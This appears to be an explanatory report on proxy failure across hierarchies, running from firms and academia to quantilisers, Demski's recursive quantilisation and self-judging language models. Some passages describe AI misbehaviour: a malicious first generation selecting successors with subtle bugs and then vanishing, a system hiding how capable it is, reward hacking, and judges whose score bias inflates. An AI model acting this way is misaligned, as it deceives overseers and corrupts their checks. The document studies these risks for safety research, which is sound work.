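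Gwern's best example combines the two levels. In 2018 the AI company DeepMind reported training a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in teams. During matches, each agent learned from internal rewards for events such as taking a flag. These rewards were proxies, since an agent could collect many points and still lose. After each set of matches, an outer process compared the agents by whether they won and replaced weak ones with mutated copies of better ones. The mutations also changed the internal rewards, so the outer process was selecting evaluators, and its meta-metric was the actual goal, winning. The levels interacted as closely as in any recursive Goodhart effect, but here the outer level corrected the inner one.

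Capture the flag is close to an ideal case. Winning is the goal by definition, results arrive quickly, and the agents cannot alter the rules. Losing destroys only one agent, which the system can replace.

Selection works less well on firms, as Gwern recognises. Firms vary and the market selects among them, but they cannot copy themselves, and a new division may lack whatever made its parent successful. Bankruptcy therefore removes failures without spreading good methods. Gwern expects it to maintain a baseline of performance, or perhaps bring modest improvement, and notes that a large company such as the retailer Sears may take decades to fail. Selection is weaker still among traditional cultures. They rarely die out and their practices change all the time, so it has little chance to improve any particular practice.

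### A model of drift and checks

John and colleagues admit that existing formal models of proxy failure are specific to particular fields, and that it is unclear what a unified model would look like. They also doubt that equilibrium models, which describe where a system settles, suit a process that may never settle. The toy model below is new to this report. It is far too simple to describe a real firm, but it shows which quantities the argument depends on.

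Let *drift* be the distance between what the lower levels pursue and the goal. It starts at zero and grows by 1 at each step, and every T steps an outer check removes half of what has built up. If drift is x just before one check, it will be x/2 + T just before the next. The peaks therefore approach the value at which x = x/2 + T, which is

$$x = 2T.$$

With a check every 10 steps, drift peaks at 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20. With a check every 100 steps, the peaks approach 200. Suppose the damage becomes irreversible when drift reaches 50, perhaps because the firm's customers have left for good. The first system survives indefinitely, but the second fails at step 50, so even a perfect check at step 100 would come too late. To prevent this, a check that removes half the drift has to come at least every 25 steps.

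In this version, drift grows by a fixed amount per step, as it would if errors only accumulated. In a recursive effect, existing errors might produce new ones, so suppose instead that drift starts above zero and grows by 5 per cent per step. A check that removes half the drift can stop it from growing over time only if drift less than doubles between checks, and doubling takes about 14 steps. With checks every 10 steps, drift is multiplied by 0.81 per cycle and shrinks towards zero, but with checks every 20 steps it is multiplied by 1.33 and grows without limit.

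Recursion therefore changes what a rare check can achieve. If errors only accumulate, checking less often allows more drift, but the drift stays bounded however rare the checks are. If errors cause further errors, drift stays bounded only when checks are frequent enough. Sufficiently frequent checks limit drift in both cases, which supports John and colleagues as long as the checks work as intended.

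### A constraint that misses part of the goal

Suppose the check happens every 10 steps, but the quantity it measures misses half of each step's drift. The visible half stays below 10, while the hidden half grows by 0.5 per step indefinitely, and total drift passes 50 at step 86. Frequent checks delay the failure but don't prevent it if they measure the wrong quantity.

Profit leaves out much of what people want from an economy. John and colleagues give the standard example of pollution, whose costs fall on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. A tax on emissions can include those costs in the price, so that profit, the measure at the top of the cascade, better tracks what people want.

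Sometimes the top benefits from a failure lower down, which John and colleagues call *proxy appropriation*. Taste receptors respond to sweetness as a sign of nutritional value, and aspartame triggers them with hardly any calories. People trying to lose weight choose it for that reason, so the receptors' failure serves their goal. But a food company can exploit the same reward system to sell people more than is good for them. The market then rewards the company for exploiting the failure, and good internal discipline makes the harm worse because a well-run company sells more of the product.

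Two commentators on the paper questioned how it assigns goals. Pernu suggested that the goal that counts is always the larger system's. John and colleagues replied that individual people's goals may matter more than the market's, as when firms profit from addiction. Bartlett objected to describing selection from above as a "hard constraint". John and colleagues answered that a firm that stays unprofitable for too long does go bankrupt, which is difficult to dispute. They added that society makes almost all the rules of market selection, so a great deal depends on how people set them. This reply supports the existence of the constraint but leaves open whether it serves anyone's goal.

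Academic research may have no suitable constraint. In *Proxy failure in academia*, Watve (2024) points out that the upper levels of a business can monitor profit directly, whereas universities and funders have no objective view of scientific progress. They judge researchers by publications and citations, and may then mistake those numbers for progress itself. Watve uses the term *predatory proxy* for a measure that replaces its goal in this way.

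The example is research on type 2 diabetes, where Watve sees many papers, large grants and lifetime achievement awards, but no success in preventing or curing the disease or reducing deaths. That is too sweeping, because a large American trial published in 2002 found that changes in diet and exercise cut new cases by more than half. But a field could have a few real successes and still use the wrong measure of success.

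Watve also explains why the upper levels may not want a better measure. Journals and authors both gain when citations rise, and funders don't have to read a candidate's papers. A cascade relies on the higher level losing something when the lower one games its proxy, but here several levels gain together.

John and colleagues accept much of this, and compare the predatory proxy to what the sociologist Robert Merton called goal displacement. They argue that displacement cannot be complete in academia, because so many people are complaining about it. The complaints show that some researchers still recognise the goal, but discipline requires people who can also withdraw money or jobs when research fails to serve it. Watve, who works outside mainstream academia, cannot do this.

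Their response to the commentaries also distinguishes *open* failure, in which a proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to anyone optimising it, from *closed* failure, in which optimisation makes the proxy worse. Relying more heavily on the proxy may still help in the first case but tends to do harm in the second. A university that can't tell which kind it faces therefore doesn't know whether to enforce its publication targets more strictly or drop them.

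### A constraint that acts too late

John and colleagues also apply the cascade to birds. In many species, females choose mates by their ornaments, which act as a proxy for quality. Natural selection limits how far ornaments can grow, because a male with too cumbersome an ornament does not survive. But John and colleagues cite the ornithologist Richard Prum, who describes species in which female choice has produced ornaments so extravagant that they may have raised the risk of extinction. Prum calls this decadence, and John and colleagues count it as part of the same cascade.

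Predators and hunger constrain individual males season after season and leave the species intact. Extinction happens only once to a species, so it may leave the world with fewer decadent species, but it can't correct the one that dies out. John and colleagues present these as initial ideas that need much more research, and the evidence for a higher extinction risk is only suggestive.

The reply to Nonacs, another commentator, describes two imaginary islands of peafowl. On one island, a predator catches peacocks with longer-than-average tails, so runaway selection for long tails never starts and the birds waste less energy on them. In the toy model, the predator corresponds to small, frequent checks, and extinction corresponds to a single check after step 50.

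Late constraints also mislead anyone who studies only the survivors. If 40 of the toy systems are checked every 10 steps and 60 are checked every 100, only the first 40 remain after step 50, and their drift never exceeds 20. An observer at that point might conclude that hierarchies keep drift under control, although most of them failed. Economists run a similar risk when they treat real firms' use of a practice as evidence that it is optimal, a tendency that John and colleagues also describe.

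A constraint from above can also be too weak to either eliminate a system or improve it. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, and the newborns race for a place. John and colleagues argue that this has favoured unusually strong forelimbs at the expense of general health. All the newborns would be better off with weaker forelimbs, because only their relative speed matters, but any one that was slower would risk missing out on a teat. John and colleagues write that species and firms can both persist despite such contests if selection from above is weak enough. They also note that athletes escape a similar contest by agreeing to ban doping, so discipline need not always come from above.

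### A constraint that lower levels can influence

Gwern describes the outer constraint on firms as uncheatable, but also remarks that large, successful corporations coast on monopoly or regulatory capture. Such a firm has changed the market conditions that determine whether it succeeds, rather than faking its results as an agent might fake a score.

Advertising may do the same on a smaller scale. Buyers discipline sellers by refusing to pay for products they do not want. Some economists hold that advertising mainly informs buyers, which should make this discipline more accurate. Others hold that it changes what buyers want, which would let sellers shape the judgement that is supposed to control them. John and colleagues describe both views and count the second as a case of proxy appropriation.

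Influence can make a check fail suddenly. Suppose the check in the toy model normally removes half the drift, but every unit of drift gives the lower levels enough influence to reduce that share by one percentage point. At a drift of 20, the check removes only 30 per cent. The most it can remove is 6.25 units, at a drift of 25. Since 10 units arrive between checks, drift keeps growing and passes 50 at step 94.

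With a check every 5 steps, peak drift settles at about 14 unless a shock pushes it above about 36. Above that level, the check removes less drift than the lower levels add, so drift keeps growing. Such a hierarchy could look well disciplined for years, and its record would be little help in predicting how it would respond to a large shock.

### Managers who judge other managers

The essay "Recursive Middle Manager Hell", on the forum LessWrong, describes what may happen at levels of a hierarchy with little outside contact. In a firm with many layers of management, a middle manager has managers above and below, and seldom deals with customers or products. Promotion depends on impressing a superior who was promoted for impressing someone else.

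This fits the earlier test for recursion. If a senior manager slightly overrates confident presentations, subordinates who present confidently will rise, and they will probably look for the same quality in their own staff. Each level chooses evaluators who agree with the level above, so a mistaken preference becomes part of the next level's standard. It can spread through the whole hierarchy as long as nothing outside contradicts it. The essay describes how organisations feel from the inside and does not measure how drift changes with the number of layers.

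Market competition still tests even such a firm as a whole, but the firm lacks a check on individual managers. According to Gwern, firms try to supply one by giving staff shares, replacing departments with outside contractors, buying smaller companies that have not yet decayed, and rewarding people on several proxies at once to make gaming harder.

Shares work best as an incentive near the top of a firm. Gwern argues that no small set of numbers can capture what a chief executive does, so a firm may have no better option than to tie the executive's pay to the share price, even though the executive will then profit from events unrelated to good management. Further down, the incentive almost disappears. A middle manager who owns one millionth of the firm and adds £100,000 to its value gains 10 pence, but might win a promotion by impressing the boss.

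### Monitoring the monitor

A firm could instead appoint someone to monitor the managers, but then someone has to monitor that person. In 1972, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed letting the monitor keep whatever the team earns after everyone else is paid. The last monitor then loses money by being lazy and needs no further supervision. Like the proxy cascade, this ends the regress by making the top level depend on profit, so it also has the faults of profit as a measure.

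In his 2007 Nobel lecture in economics, "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?", Leonid Hurwicz suggested that a chain of guardians need not be endless if some of them, at some level, would enforce the rules out of conviction. This is plausible for courts and elections, but it assumes that such people exist and hold the right positions, which a contract cannot guarantee.

David Rahman's "But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?" (2012) shows how a contract can end the regress even when the monitor is selfish, checking takes effort, and nobody else sees what the monitor sees. If monitoring succeeds in making the worker always work, the monitor can stay at home, report "working" every day, and always be right. Rahman's solution is for the owner to secretly tell the worker to shirk now and then, and to reward the monitor for reporting it, since the owner already knows the correct report on those days.

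An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose a day's checking costs the monitor £10 worth of effort, and the owner orders the worker to shirk on one random day in 100. A monitor who never checks and always reports "working" earns no bonuses. One who always checks earns a bonus on one day in 100, so checking is worthwhile if the bonus is more than £1,000. The monitor might also report shirking every day without looking, but a fine of a little over £10 for each false report makes this unprofitable.

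The owner can make the tests rarer. If the owner orders the worker not to work on one day in 1,000 and the bonus is £10,000, bonuses still cost an average of £10 a day, and the owner loses only a thousandth of the work. Effort can come as close to constant as the owner likes, but never quite constant, because the monitor needs some shirking to find. Rahman calls this *virtual* enforcement. The owner needs no second monitor, because the owner can use the secret instructions to check the first.

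The contract depends on the worker not tipping off the monitor in return for half the bonus, a temptation that grows as the tests become rarer and the bonuses larger. It also depends on the owner paying the bonus when a test succeeds, although only the owner and the worker know that there was a test. A risk-averse monitor will also want extra pay, because the income depends on rare, large bonuses.

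The owner must also be able to create a fault and recognise it as one, which is easy when the fault is an idle worker. Airport authorities similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage to see whether screeners notice, but this tests screeners only on the kinds of weapon the authorities thought to include.

The support company could test its human reviewers by slipping wrong answers into the conversations they examine and paying them for each one they catch. This requires an *independent check*, meaning information about the goal that does not come through the proxies the company is testing. One example is an engineer's visit that shows the customer's router still does not work. If the company took its test cases from low-rated conversations instead, those cases would contain hardly any friendly wrong answers, and the reviewers would have no reason to look for them.

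## Cautious optimisation at every level

Independent checks such as engineers' visits are expensive, and the company will optimise its assistant many times between them. It could limit the damage by optimising less hard. Abram Demski has proposed such caution at every level at once, in choosing an answer, the evaluator that scores answers, the way evaluators are chosen, and so on without end. Of the published proposals, his comes closest to a model of all the levels together. It starts from a simple method for one level.

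### Choosing at random from the best tenth

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantiliser*. It needs a proxy M, a fraction q and a trusted distribution D, a source of options that are rarely disastrous even if most are mediocre. It ranks the options in D by M, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests that D could consist of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The support company could use the replies its human staff would write as D, and let the assistant pick at random from the tenth that the reward model scores highest.

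Let K be the set of catastrophic options, such as replies that reveal another customer's bank details, and let c be the probability of drawing one from D. Discarding all but the best fraction q makes each surviving option 1/q times as likely as before. The quantiliser's own probability of catastrophe is therefore

$$P_Q(K) = \frac{D(K \cap \text{best } q)}{q} \le \frac{D(K)}{q} = \frac{c}{q}.$$

If c is one in a million, choosing from the best tenth raises the risk to at most one in 100,000, and choosing from the best hundredth raises it to at most one in 10,000. The bound does not depend on the proxy, so it holds even if the reward model gives its highest scores to the catastrophes.

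By the same argument, the average size of a loss is at most 1/q times its average under D. This bound holds even when the tail is heavy, as long as the average under D is finite, whereas the KL penalty gave no such protection.

Best-of-ten sampling also makes no option more than ten times as likely, but a quantiliser scores higher under the same limit. In the bell-curve example with a correlation of 0.9, the best of ten options scored 1.54 on the proxy and 1.38 on the goal. The quantiliser, which picks at random from the best tenth, averages 1.75 and 1.58. Taylor proved that of all the strategies that make no option more than 1/q times as likely, the quantiliser has the highest expected proxy score, because it raises the probability of the top-scoring options as far as the limit allows and never picks the rest.

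MIRI also discusses the objection that an agent that settles for a good result might get it by building a maximiser. A quantiliser will rarely build one if people rarely do, because that action is then unlikely under D.

### Hidden losses and hidden gains

The bound does not show how small q should be. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the goal into the proxy and a hidden remainder, G = M + W, and assumes that W averages at least −k under the trusted distribution. If W is never positive, so that the proxy never underrates an option, then

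$$E_Q[G] \ge E_Q[M] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

Suppose M follows a standard normal distribution under D and the average hidden loss k is 0.01. The guaranteed goal value is 1.65 when q is 10 per cent, peaks at 1.94 when q is about 2.6 per cent, then drops to 1.67 at 1 per cent and −6.6 at 0.1 per cent. The guarantee therefore rises and then falls as optimisation pressure increases, much as gold scores did in the experiments on reward models. To find the peak, a company has to know k, which it cannot observe.

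The guarantee fails if hidden gains can offset hidden losses. Suppose every option in the best tenth has a hidden loss of 9 and every other option has a hidden gain of 1. The hidden part averages zero under D, so k is zero, but a quantiliser that chooses from the best tenth loses 9 every time. Carey proves that when hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only plain imitation of D has any guarantee. If gains are unlimited but losses are not, either imitation or ordinary maximisation offers a better guarantee than a quantiliser. The bound on the probability of catastrophe still holds in all these cases, because good outcomes elsewhere cannot offset the probability of a catastrophe.

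Carey also trained approximate quantilisers on recordings of people playing three simple computer games, each with a faulty proxy reward. In one, a car had to get over a hill but earned reward for being far to the right. An agent trained on that reward stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. The quantilisers beat the reward-maximising agents in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation in one game but did slightly worse than it in the other two. The tests were small, and a trained network only approximates the quantiliser in the theorem.

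The bound also covers only a single decision, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If a disaster takes three moves, and a person makes each one independently one time in a thousand, people would cause the disaster once in a billion attempts. A quantiliser that picks each move from the best tenth could make every move ten times as likely, and the disaster a thousand times as likely.

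### Where the trusted distribution comes from

The company has records of its staff's replies, but none for tasks its staff have never done, and the existing records include habits it would not want an assistant to copy. It may therefore have to learn which distribution to trust by searching candidate distributions for the one that looks safest. Looking safe is only a proxy for being safe, and a hard search could exploit the difference. The company could use a quantiliser for this search too, but it would then need a trusted distribution over distributions, which it would also have to learn.

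Demski first described *recursive quantilisation* in July 2018, as a loose idea that seemed fairly hopeless but worth following. The lowest level contains plans that score well. The level above contains distributions that include only plans whose scores are accurate, and the next contains distributions over those distributions. Nobody could learn infinitely many levels one at a time, so Demski proposed learning a single trusted distribution for all of them, which would capture something like the human sense of an unsuspicious way to do things. At first the system would hardly optimise and would mostly ask people questions.

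### Learning without a gold standard

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski set out what such a system should achieve. The main example is language. Children learn to speak correctly although their parents make mistakes, their textbooks contain errors and no linguist can state all the rules. Each source is informative, but correct usage can differ from any of them. Demski wants machines to learn human norms in the same way, and lists nine criteria:

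- *No perfect feedback*: any single piece of feedback may be wrong.
- *Uncertain feedback*: people can give feedback without claiming to be sure of it.
- *Reinterpretable feedback*: the system can revise its view of what feedback meant. It might learn, for example, that someone judges less reliably just before lunch.
- *No perfect loss function*: at no level does anyone have a score that is safe to optimise fully.
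- *Learning at all levels*: the system can still learn something useful at each level, so no level should stay fixed.
- *Between-level sharing*: lessons from one level carry over to the others, as a preference for simple explanations would.
- *Process-level feedback*: people can criticise how the system reached an answer as well as the answer.
- *Whole-process feedback*: no part of the system that can adapt is exempt from such criticism.
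- *Learned generalisation*: the system learns which kinds of reasoning are bad, so that people needn't reject every bad hypothesis individually.

The fourth criterion comes from a recurring problem. Designers who cannot write down human values may try to have a machine learn them, but then they have to specify what counts as learning them correctly. If the machine learns that standard too, they have to specify how it should do so. Demski thinks each step gains something but leaves a new specification problem one level up.

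### A distribution that reproduces itself

*Learning Normativity* also gives a first formal model. Each object in it has four parts: an answer to the problem, a value function, a trusted distribution and a setting for q. To make a new object, one draws three existing ones at random and takes the value function from the first, the trusted distribution from the second and q from the third. A quantiliser with these inputs then selects the new object. The regress ends when the new objects have the same distribution as the old ones, which Demski calls a *stationary distribution*, because further levels would change nothing.

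There may be many such distributions, and the starting point determines which one the process reaches. A toy example adapted from one of Demski's shows how sensitive the outcome can be to that starting point. Each round consists of two flips of a biased coin, and records a 1 if the results differ. If the coin shows 1 with probability p, the record is 1 with probability 2p(1 − p), which becomes the new p for the next round. Both p = 0 and p = ½ stay the same from round to round, but a process that starts near 0, at p = 0.001, reaches 0.4999 after twelve rounds.

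Demski found two faults in the model. First, feedback had one fixed meaning, so the system could not learn to understand it better. Second, the first generation might be malicious. It could select innocent-looking successors with subtle bugs, then disappear from the stationary distribution, where people would look for it. People could still delete individual malicious objects from the first generation, but the system would not learn from this to avoid similar ones.

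### Systems that evaluate one another

*Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) revises the model within weeks of the first version. The objects in the revised model are *question-answering systems*. One can ask such a system about the problem at hand. One can also ask it for a value function to judge other such systems, or for a safe distribution from which to draw them.

1. People supply a first trusted distribution over systems and a first value function based on their feedback.
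2. A quantiliser uses both to produce a new distribution over systems.
3. Two systems drawn independently from it supply the next value function and the next trusted distribution.
4. The last two steps repeat until another round makes no difference.

Each system has two parents, four grandparents and so on, so the evaluations form a tree. No system evaluates itself, and Demski hopes that independently drawn evaluators will notice different mistakes. This can only work for mistakes that some of them can see. If three evaluators each independently overlook a fault one time in ten, all three overlook it one time in a thousand. But if all of them learned from the same ratings that friendly wrong answers are good, adding evaluators doesn't help.

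The design also tries to ensure that people can always correct the system while leaving it free to conclude that they did not mean what they said, two aims that seem to conflict. In the first round, the value function takes all feedback literally, so people can rule out any behaviour they object to. Later value functions may interpret the same feedback more intelligently. Ideally, people would give all their feedback before the first round. In practice, they would add more as they saw results, and after several rounds the system might be confident enough to dismiss it. Demski proposes restarting from the first round with all the feedback included, at least early in training, though restarting every time would be impractical.

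To make the scheme practical, Demski would train a faster model to imitate the distribution after each round. This borrows from *iterated amplification*, Paul Christiano's proposal for training an AI system to imitate a person helped by earlier versions of the system. In Christiano's proposal, a person makes the decision at every stage, whereas recursive quantilisation can replace human ways of reasoning with better ones. Each imitation is also a new proxy, with errors that the ideal version of the scheme does not have.

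### Six rounds to lose the guarantee

*Recursive Quantilizers II* ends with Demski's doubts about it. The most serious is that a quantiliser limits the risk in one round, but repetition can raise the risk without limit. Suppose each round's output serves as the next round's trusted distribution. The risk is then at most c/q after one round, c/q² after two, and

$$\frac{c}{q^n}$$

after n. If c is one in a million and q is a tenth, the bound reaches 1 in the sixth round and guarantees nothing.

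This can happen if the value function never changes. The best tenth of the best tenth is the best hundredth, so six rounds select the best millionth, just as one round with q at a millionth would. If the value function ranks the catastrophic millionth first, the sixth round is certain to choose a catastrophe. To keep the final risk at one in 100,000 over six rounds, the company would have to raise q to 0.68 and discard only the worst third each time. The six rounds together would then optimise no harder than a single round with q at a tenth. So recursion helps only if the value functions or the trusted distributions improve between rounds.

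A commenter compared the scheme to evolution, in which organisms can change only a little within a generation but lineages can end up almost anywhere.

A second doubt applies even to the first round. Demski argues that for every system with the right values, there are probably many equally coherent ones with different values. Suppose that under the trusted distribution, one system in a billion is good enough, and one in a million is capable but has the wrong values. To find a good one reliably, q has to be about one in a billion, which makes c/q about 1,000. A useful bound requires c to be smaller than q, so the trusted distribution would already have to favour good systems over capable ones with the wrong values.

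The first comment below the post suggests drawing candidates from close to the current system instead of from all possible ones. Catastrophes would then only have to be rare among small modifications of something good. But "small" is difficult to define. A new system might answer nearly every question as before, except that the value function it proposes gives higher scores to systems with reversed values. The harm would appear a generation or more later, so the measure of distance would have to compare the systems' descendants as well.

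### When the total risk stays finite

Demski suggests that if each round very probably improves the value functions and trusted distributions, later rounds can detect catastrophes that earlier rounds could avoid only through cautious choices. The risk per round might then fall quickly enough for the total to remain negligible.

An exact condition is easy to state, although it is an extension of Demski's sketch and not a published theorem. Suppose each round lowers the next round's c by a constant factor r, which is less than 1. The chance of a catastrophe in any round is at most the sum of the chances in each:

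$$\frac{c}{q} + \frac{rc}{q} + \frac{r^2c}{q} + \cdots = \frac{c}{q(1-r)}.$$

If c is one in a million, q is a tenth and r is one half, the total never exceeds two in 100,000, however many rounds there are. If r is 0.9, it stays below one in 10,000. If c stayed the same from round to round, the bound would grow without limit, but only by one in 100,000 per round, so it would take 100,000 rounds rather than six to reach 1.

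The condition is demanding because a round may raise the risk from c to c/q, and the next round can start from rc only if better judgement more than reverses that increase. If better judgement eliminates all but a fraction f of the catastrophes, then r = f/q, so the risk shrinks only if f is smaller than q. Harder optimisation means a smaller q, so it requires better judgement. To halve the risk each round, judgement must eliminate 95 per cent of the catastrophes when q is a tenth and 99.5 per cent when q is a hundredth.

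The comment that suggested small modifications also proposed a rule like this, requiring each new system to have half the chance of catastrophe of the last. The commenter had not worked out in detail how the risk accumulates, and warned that the rule might not be a good one. According to the formula, halving the risk is enough if the risk actually halves. But the proposal relies on earlier systems to estimate the risk, and their estimate is another proxy.

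Suppose the optimisers can detect 99 per cent of the original risk and halve that part every round, while the remaining one in 100 million consists of catastrophes that they rate highly. Over all rounds, the detectable part adds up to less than two in 100,000. The rest can grow tenfold each round and reach certainty in the eighth, only two rounds later than if the optimisers had detected none of the risk.

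Testing cannot easily replace the estimate. To be 95 per cent confident that c is below one in a million, the company would have to examine about three million randomly drawn systems without finding a catastrophic one. Each halving of that limit doubles the number of systems, so after ten halvings the company would need about three billion. It would also need a reliable way to recognise a catastrophic system without running it on anything important.

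Nobody has shown, in theory or by experiment, that rounds of recursive quantilisation improve in the way the formula requires. LessWrong's *Quantilization* lists no posts on the recursive version dated after December 2020, and describes even the basic quantiliser as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. A comment in a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantiliser an open problem. Demski came to suspect that quantilisers were the wrong starting point, partly because a quantiliser returns one moderately optimised system, whereas good reasoning may need many partial models with different expertise.

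### One bad value function

A quantiliser picks at random, so it will sometimes pick badly, and Demski worries that one bad pick could lead to others. A poor value function leads to the selection of a poor system, which then supplies the value function or the trusted distribution for another selection. Nothing in the procedure corrects this, because a sufficiently bad input of either kind produces a bad output.

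We can estimate the speed with a toy model that ignores everything else. If a fraction b of the systems are bad, and a new system is bad whenever at least one of its two parents is, the next generation's bad fraction is

$$1 - (1-b)^2 = 2b - b^2.$$

While b is small, it doubles each round. If one system in a million is bad at the start, about 65 per cent are bad after 20 rounds.

Suppose people's feedback, or a good parent's influence, repairs a share s of the systems that would have been bad. The bad fraction then changes by a factor of about 2(1 − s) per round, so it shrinks only if more than half are repaired. With s at 0.6, each round leaves 80 per cent of the previous fraction. Random choice keeps adding new errors, so the fraction doesn't reach zero. If one more system in a million goes wrong each round, the fraction settles at about five in a million.

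Demski describes the same requirement as a *basin of attraction*, a region from which the process moves towards good systems despite small errors. Each output must be better than the last, and the first trusted distribution must fall inside the region with very high probability. Being nearly inside is not enough, because in the model the bad fraction still grows by a tenth each round when 45 per cent of the bad systems are repaired.

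### Feedback on judgements about judgements

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the posts for the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that people could give useful feedback at high levels. People can say whether an answer is good, and perhaps whether a method of judging answers is good, but few could say much about a method for judging methods of judging methods. In Shah's experience, people who think at a meta level often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case.

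Demski replied that the system must be able to accept feedback at any level but does not need it at every level. One system has to answer questions at all levels, so it will reuse what it learns at one level when it answers questions at another. If people correct a judgement at the third level, the correction also shows what a good fourth-level judge would have decided. Some feedback applies at every level, such as advice on handling probabilities or a warning against manipulating the people who give feedback.

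Shah asked whether Demski would accept a version with five levels if people couldn't help at the sixth. Demski answered that the system should then reason as though it had received feedback from people with better working memories. He conceded that it might instead learn to imitate people's incompetence at high levels.

Sharing lessons across levels would save effort, but a misunderstanding in the common part of the system will recur at every level in the same direction, which was the worst case for proxy chains. The reply therefore depends on the shared lessons being right, which is most doubtful at the levels where people cannot check them.

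### Whether every level is necessary

Shah also questioned whether a method of interpreting feedback needs to be correct at every level. It may be good enough if the resulting system has a reasonable idea of what it means to be helpful or to accept correction. The training method can even be cruder than the system it produces. OpenAI's work on summarising text used a simple model of human preferences, but Shah thought similar training could teach a language model to interpret instructions sensibly at every level.

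Demski expected any fixed interpretation to fail once the system became powerful enough. Shah agreed about arbitrarily powerful systems but didn't think developers needed a method that would work for them. Developers could instead use an imperfect method, notice when it stops working, and repair it with the help of the systems they already have. For instance, a system could follow a safe policy in any situation not on an approved list, and developers could lengthen the list over time. If the list were too short, the system would only be less useful.

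Much of the disagreement depends on whether developers can tell how capable a system is. Repairing the method as they go is reasonable if they notice each failure before it becomes serious. Demski's counterexample was GPT-3, a language model that imitated many kinds of people and so did not display everything it could do. If a system is more capable than it appears, developers may apply safeguards that suit a weaker one. Shah's approach also relies on some check that the system cannot manipulate, but needs it only at the present level of capability, whereas Demski's needs good judgement to survive an unlimited number of rounds. Shah's requires less, and it seems the better plan for systems that people can still test.

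### Whether the regress has only moved

Another commenter objected in 2018 that the hierarchy would eventually run into the philosophical *problem of the criterion*. We need a standard to recognise good judgements, but we must already be able to recognise good judgements to know that the standard is good. Nostalgebraist's argument about proxies has the same form, and adding levels does not obviously answer it.

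In *Normativity*, Demski (2020) replies that the regress concerns uncertainty rather than justification. People need a way to make decisions while remaining unsure about their values, about how to learn values, and about how to judge such learning, but they do not need a final proof that their standards are right. The post compares two kinds of infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, is smaller than ω + 1, so a level placed above all the finite ones could have another above it. The first infinite cardinal, ℵ₀, does not grow when we add one. Demski wants a level that is like ℵ₀ in this respect and oversees itself as well as everything below it.

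The commenter Bunthut pointed out that any such system needs some fixed rules that it cannot revise. Demski compared these rules to the hardware of a programmable computer, which stays the same but hardly restricts what the programs can do. Another commenter, romeostevensit, preferred circular justification, in which people hold some beliefs fixed while they revise others. Demski did not object to circularity itself, but said that such theories usually rely on a fixed definition of coherence, which could itself be a poor proxy.

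These replies remove the demand for an ultimate standard, but the outcome still depends on where the process starts. A commenter on *Learning Normativity* doubted that a fixed point is worth much unless the starting point is already benign in a strong sense. At an equilibrium the systems approve of one another, but they could all share a mistake. If the company's first feedback consists of customers' ratings, the first round will favour systems that rate friendly wrong answers highly. Those systems will choose successors that do the same, and the process can settle there.

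## AI systems judged and improved by other AI systems

Demski's hierarchy is still a proposal, but developers already run training loops in which AI systems write answers, judge them and check the judges. The support company could build such a loop by replacing its customers' ratings with a language model's. Wang, Tian and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes the resulting training target as a compression of another model's approximation of human values. This adds a link to the proxy chain, and the judging model has its own blind spots.

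### A model that judges its own judgements

In 2024 Weizhe Yuan and colleagues described *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which one model writes answers, scores them and trains on its own scores. Nothing in that loop trains the model to judge better. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, therefore gave the same model a third role as a *meta-judge*, which compares its own judgements. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and first trained it to judge on a set of answers that people had ranked. A full round then has five steps:

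1. The model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts.
2. It scores every answer eleven times on a five-point scale, and the average becomes the answer's reward.
3. For each prompt, one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer form a training pair. Because the judge favours long answers, the pair consists of the shortest of the high scorers and the longest of the low scorers.
4. The model takes the answer on which its eleven scores varied most and compares the written judgements two at a time. The best and worst of them form a second kind of training pair.
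5. Training makes the preferred answers and judgements more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The resulting model starts the next round.

The team ran four rounds but trained on the judgement pairs only in the first two. They measured progress on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model and the score is corrected so that longer answers gain no advantage. The win rate rose from 22.9 per cent to 25.5 per cent after the initial training and to 39.4 per cent after the four rounds. The same loop without the meta-judge reached 35.5 per cent, so ordinary self-judging accounts for most of the gain. The meta-judge helped most in the fourth round, which added 4.0 points with it and 0.6 without it. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions that GPT-4 also judges, the score rose from 20.6 to 29.1 per cent with the meta-judge and to 27.3 per cent without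 it, a difference within the margin of error.

A model can improve when other models judge and train it, even with no new information about what people want. The data-processing inequality limits how much information about people's preferences this process can contain, but the process can still make better use of the information it already has. For example, an average of eleven noisy scores ranks answers better than a single score does, and training on that better ranking can improve the model that writes the answers.

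### Scores that rise to the ceiling

The judges became more biased. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the higher score 63.0 per cent of the time before training and 97.7 per cent after one round. When the scores were equal, it preferred the judgement that came first 47.8 per cent of the time before training and 87.8 per cent after. The average score the judge gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds.

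A meta-judge that always prefers the higher score adds no information to the scores. If it prefers the higher score in 63.0 per cent of comparisons, each comparison can add at most 0.95 bits of information beyond which score was higher, and at 97.7 per cent this limit falls to 0.16 bits.

This bias meets the earlier test for recursion, and in this case its growth has been measured. The meta-judge's bias towards high scores determined which judgements the model learned from. The model then gave higher scores as a judge and became more biased as a meta-judge. Its preference for the higher score exceeded an even split by 13 percentage points before the round and by 48 points after it, a 3.7-fold increase that brought the excess close to its maximum of 50.

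Even so, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose in every round. Inflation alone does not change the ranking of answers until scores cluster at the maximum, and the team stopped training the judge after the second round. GPT-4, the evaluator for AlpacaEval 2, was outside the training loop, but it is also a language model and may favour some of the same answers as the judge. Wu and colleagues also compared the judge's rankings with human rankings on 190 prompts. Agreement improved at first, but the gain did not last. They think this was probably because the judge had adapted to the model's own answers, which differ from the answers people had ranked.

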